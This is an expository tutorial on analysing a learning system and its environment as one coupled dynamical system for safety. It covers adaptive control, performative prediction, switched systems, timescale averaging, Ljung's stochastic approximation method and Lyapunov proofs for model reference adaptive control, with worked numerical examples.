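# Analysing a learning system and its environment as one dynamical system for safety

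## Why tests of a frozen system can miss what a learning system does

A dynamical system is a set of quantities and a rule that determines their next values from their current ones. A room with a heater is one example. A machine-learning model that keeps learning after release forms a dynamical system with its environment, because the model acts on the environment, the environment returns data, and the data change the model. Adaptive control, which developed around autopilot design in the 1950s, studies controllers that retune themselves in operation. Performative prediction, a much newer branch of machine learning, studies predictions that alter what they predict. Both fields offer ways to analyse what a learner and its environment can do together, and whether any of it is dangerous.

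In most safety testing, a developer freezes the model, tests it and then releases it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems that keep changing through fine-tuning, retraining and new tools. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that the benchmark report, the red-team review (a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour), the integration tests and any outside sign-off all refer to one exact set of the model's stored numbers. After an update, they describe a system that is no longer in use.

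*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." It is worth repeating the tests on every new version, but each test still examines a frozen system. A system can pass at every version and still fail because of how it changes from one version to the next.

### Two loops and two equations

A boiler on a timer runs in open loop. It heats for an hour each morning, however warm the house already is. A thermostat closes the loop, because the boiler then turns on or off based on the measured temperature, and its heat changes that temperature. A closed loop can correct for cold days and open windows, but it can also become unstable, because a correction that is too late or too strong causes the next error.

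A learning controller adds an outer loop around this one, which adjusts the parameters the inner loop uses to control the temperature. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Retuning can also be open loop. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, give the example of airliner autopilots that look up their settings in a table by speed and altitude. This scheme doesn't measure whether the new settings helped, so it can fail if the table stops matching the aircraft.

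To analyse both loops at once, call the *state* x everything about the environment and the running system, apart from the learned numbers, that affects what happens next. The *parameters* θ are the numbers that learning changes, and the *update law* is the rule that changes them. Then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), θ(t), disturbance)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η h(θ(t), x(t))

Here f describes how the environment and the running system behave, the disturbance represents outside influences, h gives the direction of each correction, and the learning rate η sets its size. The two lines together are the *coupled system*. When η is zero, only the first line still describes any change, and this is the *frozen system* that an ordinary pre-release test examines.

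| Part | Thermostat that tunes itself | Recommender that retrains on clicks |
|---|---|---|
| State x | Room and wall temperature, the tuner's running totals | Users' tastes, the catalogue, the log of past clicks |
| Parameters θ | Estimates of how fast the house loses heat and how strongly the heater warms it | The numbers that score each item for each user |
| Disturbance | Weather, visitors, open windows | News, fashion, choices that owe nothing to the recommender |
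| f | Heat flows, with the heater run according to θ | Users see what θ ranks highest, click, and change their tastes |
| h | Shift the estimates to shrink the gap between predicted and measured temperature | Refit the scores to the log |

The thermostat column resembles a simulation in *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control for linear systems with performance guarantees* (2024). In that simulation, the room should normally be at 22°C and should not fall below 21°C, and the controller's estimate of the building improves over a few days. For the recommender, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) represents users' preferences and the algorithm's parameters as separate vectors that influence each other.

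*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a kind of recommender that makes recommendations, observes the feedback and then retrains on all the data so far. Last year's clicks therefore still affect tomorrow's parameters, so the click log, though easy to overlook, has to count as part of the system's state. So do the running totals that a self-tuning thermostat keeps between measurements.

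Treating θ as one of the changing quantities makes the system harder to analyse. Landau and colleagues note that a linear system becomes nonlinear once its unknown parameters are treated as extra states, because one changing quantity then multiplies another. The standard tests for linear systems are then no longer conclusive, as a small example shows.

### Safe at every setting, unstable in use

Suppose a system has two errors, x₁ and x₂, and one learned setting that can take only two values. At each step the errors change as follows:

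Setting 1: x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂

Setting 2: x₁ becomes 0.5x₁, and x₂ becomes 2x₁ + 0.5x₂

The matrix A₁ has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and A₂ has rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5. When all the eigenvalues of a linear system like this are smaller than 1 in size, the state decays to zero in the long run from any starting point. If a tester freezes the system at setting 1 and starts it from (0, 1), the state shrinks to a size of about 0.04 after ten steps. Setting 2 is the same system with the two coordinates swapped, so it also passes.

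When A₁ and A₂ alternate, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), then (1, 4.25), then (9, 2.125), then (4.5, 19.1), and after ten steps its length is about 1,770. The product A₂A₁ has rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4.25). Its larger eigenvalue is about 4.49, so each pair of steps can multiply the state's length by about that much.

Even a sensible-sounding update rule can produce this instability. Under setting 1, the second error halves, while twice its size is added to the first. Setting 2 does the reverse. Suppose the learner always picks the setting that halves whichever error is currently larger. From (0, 1) it picks setting 1, which makes the first error the larger, so it then picks setting 2, and it continues indefinitely in the same alternation that makes the system unstable.

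Stability depends on how fast the learner switches between settings. If it has to hold each setting for at least five steps, the state is smaller at the end of every hold than at the start, and the system is stable however the holds vary in length. If it alternates every four steps, the state still grows slightly. Testing setting 1 or setting 2 on its own could not reveal this, because the switching speed is not a property of either setting.

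Control theorists call such arrangements switched linear systems and use them to model, for example, a drone in gusty wind, whose dynamics keep changing unpredictably. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) gives an even starker pair of matrices. Each alone brings any state to exactly zero in two steps, but their product multiplies some states by four. The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth factor per step over all possible switching orders. The system is stable under every order exactly when this number is below 1, a result restated in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (2026). For the pair A₁ and A₂, it is at least 2.1. No algorithm can decide for every pair of matrices whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1.

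That test is also stricter than a learning system needs, because it covers every order of switching and a given update law produces only some. The five-step rule above is safe even though the pair fails the worst-case test badly. This is a good reason to include the update law in the analysis instead of treating parameter changes as if an adversary chose them.

### What to demand of the coupled system

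"Safe" can mean several different things here, and a proof of one may say nothing about the others.

- *Boundedness*: there is some number that the state and parameters never exceed. The number may be enormous.
- *Convergence*: the state and parameters approach fixed values as time goes on.
- *Staying in a safe set*: the state remains inside a specified region at every step, for every disturbance within a stated range.
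- *A limit on the transient*: before the system settles, its largest excursion, or the time it spends out of range, stays below a stated figure.
- *An acceptable final outcome*: the place where the system settles meets a standard that somebody has set independently of the learner's own error.

In the heating simulation, the controller receives a heavy penalty whenever the room is colder than 21°C, but the penalty does not rule out such temperatures. A soft constraint like this is weaker than the safe-set property, even if the two lead to similar behaviour when conditions are favourable.

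Convergence is the property that mathematicians most often prove, but a system that converges can still reach large values first. For example, suppose a quantity x triples at every step without intervention, and a controller has to estimate this growth factor. The controller subtracts θx, where θ is its current estimate, which gives x(t+1) = (3 − θ(t)) x(t). It calculates the error in its estimate from the ratio of the new x to the old one, then moves the estimate a fifth of the way to the true value, so θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.2 (3 − θ(t)). If θ = 0 and x = 1 at the start, the estimate improves at every step, but x climbs to about 26 before it goes to zero.

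If the equipment breaks at x = 10, the convergence proof is still correct, but it does not rule out that failure. Testing the controller's final parameters would not reveal the problem either, because at θ = 3 the frozen system returns to zero in one step. Landau and colleagues call the harmful interval the adaptation transient and count it among the disadvantages of adaptation, since a fixed controller designed to tolerate the uncertainty behaves as intended from the start.

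Slower learning can make a system less safe. In this example, lowering η to 0.1 raises the peak to about 540. The matrix pair became safe when the learner changed its setting less often, because both settings were stable. Here the starting setting is unstable, and every step spent near it does damage.

A learning system can also converge to a bad outcome. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) models each user's opinion as a number between 0 and 1, and each recommendation moves that opinion a fraction α of the way towards the content shown. The platform shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, a user who starts at 0.52 reaches 0.98 after thirty steps, and one who starts at 0.48 falls to 0.02. The model is deliberately crude (the platform knows every opinion, and people engage only with what they agree with),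 but the logic is sound. Opinions converge until each recommendation matches its user almost perfectly, so the recommender has almost no error left to correct, even though two people who began nearly in agreement are now at opposite ends of the scale.

### Fixed points, contractions and Lyapunov functions

The proofs rely mainly on three ideas. The first is a *fixed point*, a value that the update rule leaves unchanged. Suppose a service forecasts a delay of θ minutes on a road, and drivers who see the forecast avoid the road, so the actual delay is 10 − 0.5θ minutes. The service then uses the observed delay as its next forecast. A forecast of 6⅔ minutes is a fixed point because it leads to an actual delay of 6⅔ minutes, so the next forecast is the same.

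A *contraction* is a rule that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The traffic rule is one, because any two forecasts lead to delays half as far apart. Starting from a forecast of 5, repeating the rule gives 7.5, then 6.25, then 6.9, approaching 6⅔. A contraction on a space without gaps has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the rule from any starting point leads to it.

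A *Lyapunov function* V is a non-negative quantity that never increases along the system's path. The usual example is the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. The marble can never climb higher than its starting energy allows, and we know this without working out its route. In the matrix example, V = x₁² + 16x₂² falls at every step under setting 1, and 16x₁² + x₂² falls at every step under setting 2, but no single Lyapunov function works for both. In the alternating run, x₁² + 16x₂² starts at 16, drops to 8 under setting 1, and jumps to 290 at the next step, under setting 2.

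According to *Polynomial Norms*, a switched system is stable under every order of switching if and only if there is a single function of a certain polynomial type whose value shrinks under each of the system's matrices. This function can be hard to find. For one pair of matrices in the paper, the search fails with polynomials of degree two and four and succeeds at degree six.

Designers of adaptive controllers turned to Lyapunov functions after an earlier method failed. The MIT rule, an update law from 1958, adjusted the parameters by gradient descent on the squared error. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, it could make the loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Designers fixed this by choosing an update law for which a suitable Lyapunov function exists, usually one that includes the parameter error.

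The word "stable" has two meanings here. A fixed point of a dynamical system is stable when paths that start close to it stay close. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as *performatively stable* when it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. Retraining such a model returns the same model, so it is a fixed point of retraining, but the definition does not require that models which start close to it stay close under retraining.

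If the drivers react more strongly, so that the delay is 10 − 1.5θ, a forecast of 4 minutes comes true and is performatively stable. But a forecast of 5 produces a delay of 2.5, and repeated retraining then produces delays of 6.25, 0.6 and 9.1, each further from 4 than the one before. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) states more generally that performatively stable models exist at any finite strength of feedback, but retraining can diverge. Some machine-learning work also uses "stability" to mean a model's resistance to changes in its data. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this usage with the control engineer's.

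Performative prediction also simplifies the coupled system. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that, in the framework's basic form, deploying the same model always yields the same distribution of data, whatever came before. In terms of the two equations, x moves immediately to its response to θ. This assumption is fairly accurate for drivers choosing a route, but not for users whose tastes shift over months.

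### The order of an analysis

A full analysis has eight steps, and it helps to take them in this order.

1. Write down the loop. List the state, parameters, disturbances and update law, including logs and human reactions. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) draws the boundary wide enough to take in users, other software and institutional rules. A proof cannot cover a feedback path that the equations omit.
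2. Choose the property, with numbers: which region, what peak, over how long. Analysts who leave this until later tend to prove whatever is easiest, which is often boundedness.
3. Compare speeds. If the parameters move far more slowly than the state, an averaged equation for the parameters alone may do. In the alternating example they move equally fast, and only the full pair of equations will serve.
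4. Seek a proof, by a contraction or a Lyapunov function that covers state and parameters together.
5. Attack its assumptions. Add delay, noise and behaviour that the equations leave out, and look for the smallest addition that breaks the result.
6. Enforce limits on actions and on updates that hold even if the proof turns out not to apply.
7. Measure the feedback in the real system. Whether the traffic forecast settled or diverged depended on one number, 0.5 or 1.5, and no amount of theory supplies it.
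8. Judge the outcome. Find where the system settles and ask whether the people who live with the result would accept it. The learner's own error cannot answer that, as the users at 0.02 and 0.98 show.

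## Slow learning: replacing the loop by an averaged equation

The matrix pair in the last section became unstable because the learned setting changed as fast as the state did. Many learners are much slower. A self-tuning thermostat may need days to learn how quickly a house loses heat, while the room responds to the heater within an hour. During that hour the thermostat's parameters hardly move, so the room behaves almost as if they were fixed. Over a week, the parameters respond to the average of many temperature readings, and any single reading has little effect. *Timescale separation* uses this difference in speed to reduce the coupled system to an equation in the parameters alone.

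1. Hold θ fixed. This gives the frozen system.
2. Let the state settle, either to a constant or to a steady pattern of fluctuation.
3. Average the correction h(θ, x) over that settled behaviour. The result, h̄(θ), depends only on θ.
4. Study the equation dθ/dτ = h̄(θ), where τ is a slow clock that advances by η at each step.

A resting point of this equation is a value of θ at which the corrections cancel on average. It is stable if h̄ pushes θ back towards it from every side. An ordinary pre-release test carries out the first two steps for one value of θ, while averaging does so for every value the learner might reach and then gives the direction in which learning will move θ from each.

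### Learning rate against feedback strength

Suppose a service publishes a forecast θ, people react to it, and the service then moves its forecast part of the way towards the outcome x:

x(t+1) = s + bθ(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(x(t) − θ(t))

The number b is the feedback strength. It is negative for a self-defeating forecast, such as a traffic warning that keeps drivers away, and positive for a self-reinforcing one, such as a sales forecast that a shop uses to choose which books to put in its window.

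If θ is held fixed, x settles at s + bθ after one step, so the averaged equation is dθ/dτ = s − (1 − b)θ. Its resting point is s/(1 − b). The gap between θ and this point shrinks if b is below 1 and grows if b is above 1. The learning rate affects only how much the slow time τ advances per step, so it cannot change whether the gap shrinks or grows.

We can check this against the full system of two equations, whose eigenvalues solve λ² − (1 − η)λ − ηb = 0.

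| b | η | Size of largest eigenvalue | Gap from the resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 2.24 | Grows fivefold every two steps |
| −5 | 0.1 | 0.71 | Roughly halves every two steps, while swinging from side to side |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.095 | Grows by about 9.5% a step |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.018 | Grows by about 1.8% a step |
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 1.002 | Grows by about 0.2% a step |

With b = −5 and s = 60, a forecast of 10 comes true. If the service starts with a forecast of 11 (and x at 10) and updates fully at each step, its forecasts run 11, 10, 5, 10, 35. With η = 0.1, the forecast dips to about 9.7 and is within 0.02 of the right value after ten steps. People overreact in the opposite direction to the forecast, and making only a tenth of the full update at each step damps that overreaction.

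With b = 1.2, each outcome lies on the same side of the resting point as the forecast but further out. The forecast therefore moves away from the resting point without oscillating, and a smaller step only slows it. The gap between the forecast and the resting point takes about 130 steps to grow tenfold at η = 0.1, and about 1,170 at η = 0.01. Slower learning can therefore stabilise the system under self-defeating feedback of any strength, but it only delays divergence when self-reinforcing feedback exceeds 1. Preventing that divergence requires changing something other than the speed, such as what the learner fits, for instance by adding a penalty on large parameters.

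The averaged equation does not determine how small η must be for the full system to converge. For b = −5, the full system converges only when η is below 0.2. If people reacted to the forecast immediately, the limit would be 1/3, so a one-step lag lowers it considerably. For b between −1 and 1, the system converges for every η up to 1, so the learner does not need to be slowed.

### Ljung's method for noisy learners

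Real corrections are noisy, and current data depend on all the earlier parameters. The control theorist Lennart Ljung found a general way to handle both problems. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), Ljung recalls simulating self-learning classifiers in 1970. Some converged and some diverged, depending on how a certain function changed sign around the expected resting point. Ljung's *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms* (1976; journal version 1977) extended this observation to a wide class of learning algorithms.

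Over a window of many small updates, θ barely changes, so the data look like those of the frozen system at the current θ. The total correction over the window is then h̄(θ) times the sum of the step sizes, plus noise that largely cancels. The parameters therefore follow the differential equation more closely as the steps shrink. To make this rigorous, Ljung assumes some smoothness and three more substantial conditions.

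- *Shrinking steps.* The learning rate falls towards zero, so that the noise dies out, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity. Otherwise θ might stop before it arrived. The choice η(t) = 1/t qualifies.
- *A stable frozen system.* At each θ in the region of interest, the state settles when θ stays fixed.
- *Bounded iterates.* The parameters and the data return again and again to a bounded region from which the differential equation leads to the resting point.

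Under these conditions, θ converges to the resting point with probability one. Ljung also proves, under mild extra conditions on the noise, that θ can converge only to stable resting points. This second result can be used to prove that an algorithm fails, because the algorithm will not converge to the intended answer if that answer is an unstable resting point.

The boundedness condition is needed because corrections can grow so quickly with θ that a shrinking learning rate does not keep θ bounded. A common remedy is projection, which moves θ back into an allowed region whenever an update takes it outside. But a badly chosen region can create a false resting point on its boundary.

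In one of Ljung's examples, a classifier sorts incoming numbers into two classes and puts the boundary halfway between the averages of the numbers it has assigned to each, so it learns from its own labels. The numbers come from two separate clusters, centred on −2 and 2. When the clusters are equally common, the differential equation has one stable resting point, with the boundary at 0. But when 99% of the numbers come from the left cluster, as they might if the right cluster represented rare faults, a second stable resting point appears, with the boundary at about −1.8. This is inside the common cluster, and the classifier flags nearly 40% of ordinary values as outliers.

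Simulation produced this bad outcome only after several attempts, and Ljung remarks that simulations alone might have suggested the classifier always converged correctly. Solving the differential equation from a grid of starting points showed both outcomes. I think this is the best practical reason to use averaging even when its conditions hold only roughly.

### When the environment learns too

In Ljung's setting, the state settles at a speed set by its own dynamics. In other systems, the fast part is often itself a noisy learner. In some reinforcement learning systems, for example, one component estimates how well the current behaviour performs while another slowly changes that behaviour. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, extended the differential-equation method to such pairs. Each component has its own shrinking step size, and the ratio of the slow component's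 step size to the fast component's goes to zero.

Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, describes the slow part as "quasi-static" on the fast part's time scale, and the fast part as "quasi-equilibrated" on the slow part's. If the fast part has a single stable equilibrium for each value of the slow part, and the resulting slow equation does too, both parts converge. If the fast part has several equilibria, the theory gives only a range of directions in which the slow part may move, and Borkar describes choosing among them as an open challenge.

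Boundedness is still an assumption that the analyst must establish separately. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a critical prerequisite that researchers widely consider hard to prove.

People who react to a model are also a learning environment. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) models them as having memory, so they approach their full response to a model gradually. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show that which side adapts faster can determine where the system settles. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers adapt weekly, they do better by anticipating how it will react to them. The two cases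 lead to different equilibria, and in one standard model both sides prefer the equilibrium that arises when the filter adapts faster. The results assume that one side adapts much faster than the other.

### A sign test for slow adaptation

For adaptive controllers in continuous time, the averaged equation leads to a simple test. Let θ be the error in a single parameter. An input signal φ(t) multiplies this error, and the product passes through the controlled system, which delays and weakens it, before it appears as a measured error e(t). The update law multiplies that measurement by the signal again:

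dθ/dt = −γ φ(t) e(t)

When the parameter error θ changes slowly, e is approximately θ times φ filtered through the same system. So dθ/dt is, on average, −γθ times the average product of φ and its filtered version. The parameter error decays if this average product is positive and grows if it is negative.

*On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves this when γ is small enough, the frozen system is stable, and the signal is periodic and persistently exciting (varied enough to determine all the unknown parameters). With several parameters, the average product is a matrix. Adaptation is stable if all the eigenvalues of this matrix have positive real parts, and unstable if any has a negative real part.

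Suppose the system consists of two identical lags in series, each with a time constant of 1, and φ is a sine wave of amplitude 1. At frequency 0.5, the filtered wave trails the original by 53 degrees, and the average product is 0.24. At frequency 2, it trails by 127 degrees, so the two waves mostly have opposite signs, and the average is −0.06. Adaptation is stable with the slow wave and unstable with the fast one. If the signal contains both, adaptation is stable as long as the fast wave has less than twice the amplitude of the slow one.

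Halving γ halves the rate at which the error grows, but the error still grows, just as a smaller η could not fix the forecast with b = 1.2. Kokotovic and colleagues note that parameters can drift even at "infinitesimally low adaptation gains". Their remedy is to filter the signals to reduce the influence of harmful frequencies, which matter most when the real system has lags that the designer's equations omit.

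The proof requires a signal that does not depend on the state or the parameters. In a working adaptive controller, the signal usually depends on them, so the test holds only near a particular trajectory.

### Where averaging fails

*The environment may be as slow as the learner.* Suppose drivers act on forecasts two steps older than before, so that x(t+1) = s − 5θ(t−2). Learning at η = 0.1, which used to converge, now diverges, with the error growing by about 0.6% a step, although learning at η = 0.05 still converges. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) models a similar delay, in which current data mix people's responses to many past models. A learning rate is slow only relative to the environment's settling time, which an operator has to measure and which may change.

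*Real steps have a finite size.* *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) studies controllers that use an optimisation algorithm to steer a physical system, such as a power grid, to its best operating point. Even when the physical system is stable on its own, the combined system may be unstable if the algorithm and the physical system run at speeds that are too similar. The paper also finds that accelerated gradient descent, which works well offline, is generally unsuitable inside such a loop.

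Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory*, derive an explicit limit on the step size from how strongly each part contracts and how sensitive it is to the other. For the forecast with b = −5, their formula guarantees convergence for η below 0.1, half the true limit. With b = 1.2 their assumptions fail, as they should. Bounds of this kind can be much stricter than necessary, according to the survey *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021). Bianchi and Dörfler (2024), in *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, prove that some loops of this type are stable without any difference in speed between the two parts.

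*The frozen system may become unstable while θ is converging.* At a θ where this happens, the state never settles, so there is nothing to average. In the last section's tripling example, x grew large for this reason even though θ moved steadily to its correct value. Projection can keep θ among the values that make the frozen system stable, if the designer knows them. Ljung points out that the designer of a self-tuning regulator does not know these values, because they depend on the system the regulator is learning.

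*Rare large fluctuations can move the parameters far from the averaged path.* Deployed learners often keep a constant learning rate to follow a changing world, so the noise never dies out. *Large Deviations in Fast-Slow Systems* (Bouchet, Grafke and colleagues, 2015) explains that over any fixed period the slow variables stay close to the averaged path if the fast and slow timescales are far enough apart. Over much longer periods, chance fluctuations push them from one stable resting point to another. The average time before such a move grows roughly as exp(V/α), where α is the ratio of the fast timescale to the slow one and V measures how hard it is to escape the resting point.

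If V = 1, the exponential is about 22,000 at α = 0.1 and 485 million at α = 0.05, so halving α can make escapes negligible. But a developer may run many copies, and if a thousand independent copies each take 22,000 time units on average to escape, an escape occurs about every 22 units. Everyday fluctuations also don't give a reliable estimate of V, because the bell curve that fits them generally gives the wrong odds for large deviations.

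*Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) found such escapes in an economic model where a government learns from data that its own policy affects. One differential equation describes how the government's beliefs move towards an equilibrium, and another describes how they repeatedly escape from it. According to QuantEcon's lecture on the model, also called *Escaping Nash Inflation*, the government then spends long spells near a better outcome. The mathematics does not guarantee that an escape will lead to a better outcome.

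### From the limit to a finite deployment

Ljung's convergence theorem describes what happens as the number of updates goes to infinity, but a deployment may end long before that limit is relevant. With η(t) = 1/t, the slow clock reads about 7.5 after a thousand updates and 14.4 after a million. Doubling the latter reading would take nearly two trillion updates. Ljung also bounds the probability that θ strays from the averaged path, but intends the bound to establish the link between the algorithm and the differential equation, not to supply numerical probabilities.

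The two timescales can take many updates to separate. For example, a two-timescale scheme may use fast steps of n^(−0.6) and slow steps of 1/n. The fast steps are then only 2.5 times as large as the slow ones at the tenth update and 16 times as large at the thousandth. The theory's main assumption is therefore weakest early in a deployment, when the parameters are furthest from their final values.

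A short trial can also make a diverging system look stable. With b = 1.2 and η = 0.01, a gap of 1% grows to only about 1.2% over a hundred updates, which ordinary noise could easily hide. After 2,000 more updates at the same rate, it would exceed 60%. An operator who has slowed the learner for safety therefore needs a longer trial, or a direct measurement of b, to tell a stable system from one that is diverging slowly.

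## Proving stability with the parameter error counted as part of the state

Averaging requires learning to be slow and the frozen system to be stable at every parameter value along the way. A controller for an unstable machine may meet neither condition, because its initial settings may fail to stabilise the machine, and it then has to learn fast. Designers of adaptive controllers therefore looked for proofs that hold at any learning speed. They found them by tracking two errors together: how far the state is from its target, and how far the parameters are from values that would make the controller work.

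### The MIT rule and delay

The MIT rule of 1958, the gradient-descent law from the first section, took account of the first error only. If e is the gap between the actual output and the desired one, the rule is

dθ/dt = −γ e (∂e/∂θ)

where the adaptation rate γ sets how fast θ moves.

Suppose θ is a gain that multiplies a constant command r, and the correct gain is 1. If the output responded instantly, the error would be (θ − 1)r, its derivative with respect to θ would be r, and θ would approach 1 for any command. Suppose instead that two lags, each with a time constant of 1, separate the gain from the output, and the controller still uses r as the derivative. The measured error now reflects older values of θ, so θ keeps moving after it reaches 1 and overshoots. The loop is stable only if γr² is below 2. With γ = 0.5, the gain settles when the command is 1. If the operator raises the command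 to 3 without changing the controller, γr² becomes 4.5 and the error oscillates, growing by a factor of about 2.4 with each cycle.

In *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, Parks (1966) noted that such instability can appear even in quite simple loops and proposed deriving the update law from a Lyapunov function instead. In *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, Lindorff and Carroll credit Parks, Rang, and Shackcloth and Butchart with the first laws of this kind.

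### A model to imitate

*Model reference adaptive control* starts with a reference model, a set of equations describing how the designer wants the real system to behave. The designer first finds a controller that would make the system match the model if all the parameters were known, then finds an update law for the unknown parameters.

Take a system with one state and one unknown number a:

dx/dt = ax + u

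Here u is the control action. Let the reference model be dx_m/dt = −x_m + r, which follows a command r smoothly. If the designer knew a, the choice u = −(a + 1)x + r would make x obey the same equation as the reference model. Since a is unknown, the controller uses u = −kx + r and adjusts the gain k, which matches the reference model when it equals k* = a + 1.

This substitution is an example of *certainty equivalence*, in which one designs the controller as if the parameters were known, then uses the current estimates as if they were correct. Liberzon (2013), in *Nonlinear and Adaptive Control*, states that the vast majority of adaptive control techniques rely on it. The estimates may be badly wrong while the controller is acting on them, so the Lyapunov proof has to cover that period too.

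### The derivation

The simplest task is to bring x to zero and keep it there, so r = 0 and the model stays at rest. With the update law dk/dt = γx², the coupled system is

dx/dt = (a − k)x

dk/dt = γx²

The natural first attempt at a Lyapunov function is x²/2. Its rate of change is (a − k)x², which is positive whenever k is below a, so this attempt fails just when the controller is weakest. Adding the parameter error repairs it:

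V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ), with k* = a + 1

1. The first term changes at the rate x(dx/dt) = (a − k)x².
2. The second changes at the rate (k − k*)(dk/dt)/γ = (k − k*)x².
3. In the sum, k cancels and a − k* = −1 remains, so dV/dt = −x².

While k is too small, x can grow, but k then moves towards k* fast enough that V still falls. The designer cannot compute V, because it depends on the unknown a, but the controller doesn't use V. It runs only the update law, which uses only the measured x and the chosen γ.

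Since V never exceeds its starting value, x and k both stay bounded. Integrating dV/dt = −x² shows that the integral of x² over all time is at most the starting value of V. A function with a finite integral can still keep rising to the same height in narrower and narrower pulses, but those pulses would need steeper and steeper sides. Because x and k are bounded, dx/dt is bounded too, which rules out such pulses, so x must go to zero. This last step is *Barbalat's lemma*. It applies only to paths already known to be bounded. Liberzon mentions a famous paper in which Monopoli overlooked this condition while trying to prove an adaptive system stable. For many years, people tried to work out whether the paper's claim was nevertheless true.

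The proof does not show that k reaches k*. Once x is zero, V stops falling and k stops changing, whatever value k has reached. The regulator raises k until a gain works, which the University of Illinois lecture notes describe as closer to an exhaustive search through controller gains than to estimation.

### The peak before convergence

We can find the exact path of this system because x² + (k − a)²/γ stays constant along it. Suppose a = 3, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0.

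| | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest x | 3.16 | 1.38 |
| Time of the peak | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Bound on x from V | 4.12 | 1.61 |
| Final k (k* = 4) | 6.16 | 7.36 |

In both cases, x grows until k reaches 3 and then decays to zero. The proof covers both controllers, but if the equipment fails when x exceeds 2, the slower controller breaks it, because x stays above that limit for about 0.65 time units. Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, list extremely large signals before convergence among the three fundamental problems of the field.

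A test at the final k would pass a controller that has already exceeded the limit, as in the tripling example from the first section. A test at k = 0, where the frozen system is unstable, would reject a controller that brings x to zero.

The Lyapunov function gives an upper bound on the peak of x. Because x²/2 can never exceed the starting value of V, x can never exceed the square root of x(0)² + (k(0) − k*)²/γ. This bound is 1.61 when γ = 10, which proves that x stays below 2, but it rises to 4.12 when γ = 1, which is too large to prove this. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) computes the same kind of bound for systems with many states, from the initial state error and the initial parameter error.

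But the bound depends on a. If a were 10 instead of 3, the controller with γ = 10 would peak at 3.32. To keep the peak from exceeding 2 from these starting values, γ must be at least a²/3, so no single γ works for every a. Liberzon presents the ability to handle any real value of the unknown parameter as the main feature of an adaptive controller. That claim is correct for boundedness and convergence, but it doesn't extend to a fixed limit on the peak. A designer who wants a safety limit therefore needs an upper limit on a before the controller starts, or a separate mechanism that enforces the safety limit during the transient.

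Starting closer to the target barely lowers the peak of x. From x(0) = 0.01 with γ = 1, x still peaks at 3.00, but later, at about t = 2.1. At t = 1, x is only 0.2, so a short trial would look harmless. The controller learns from x alone, and x has to become large before k changes much.

### Persistent excitation

Both final gains in the table are far above k* = 4, and the faster learner ends further away. Since k* = a + 1, a final k of 6.16 corresponds to an estimate of 5.16 for a, whose true value is 3. Even if k starts at exactly 4, with x(0) = 1 and γ = 1, it rises to 4.41 as x decays to zero. By driving x to zero, the controller removes the data that could correct the estimate. *Accelerating Adaptive Systems via Normalized Parameter Estimation Laws* (2025) describes a similar one-state example in which the estimate almost stops changing as the state approaches zero.

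Now give the controller a constant command, r = 1. The same derivation, with the tracking error e = x − x_m in place of x, gives the update law dk/dt = γex and again makes V fall, this time at the rate e². The tracking error obeys

de/dt = −e − (k − k*)x

As x approaches 1, any error in k keeps pushing x away from the model. The tracking error can stay at zero only if k = k*, so k converges to 4. A steady command is enough here because there is only one parameter to learn.

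With two unknowns, a steady signal may not be enough. A shopper who always buys one apple and one pear can learn the price of the pair but never the price of either fruit. *Persistent excitation* is the condition that rules this out. Let φ(t) be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. It is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, over every window of length T,

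∫ φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ dt ≥ αI

The squared signal along every direction in parameter space must add up to at least α within every window. The shopper's signal fails this condition because it adds up to zero along the direction in which one price rises and the other falls by the same amount. The condition also has to hold for ever. In the example with r = 0 and γ = 1, x² adds up to only 6.16 over all time, so the sum within a window eventually falls below α.

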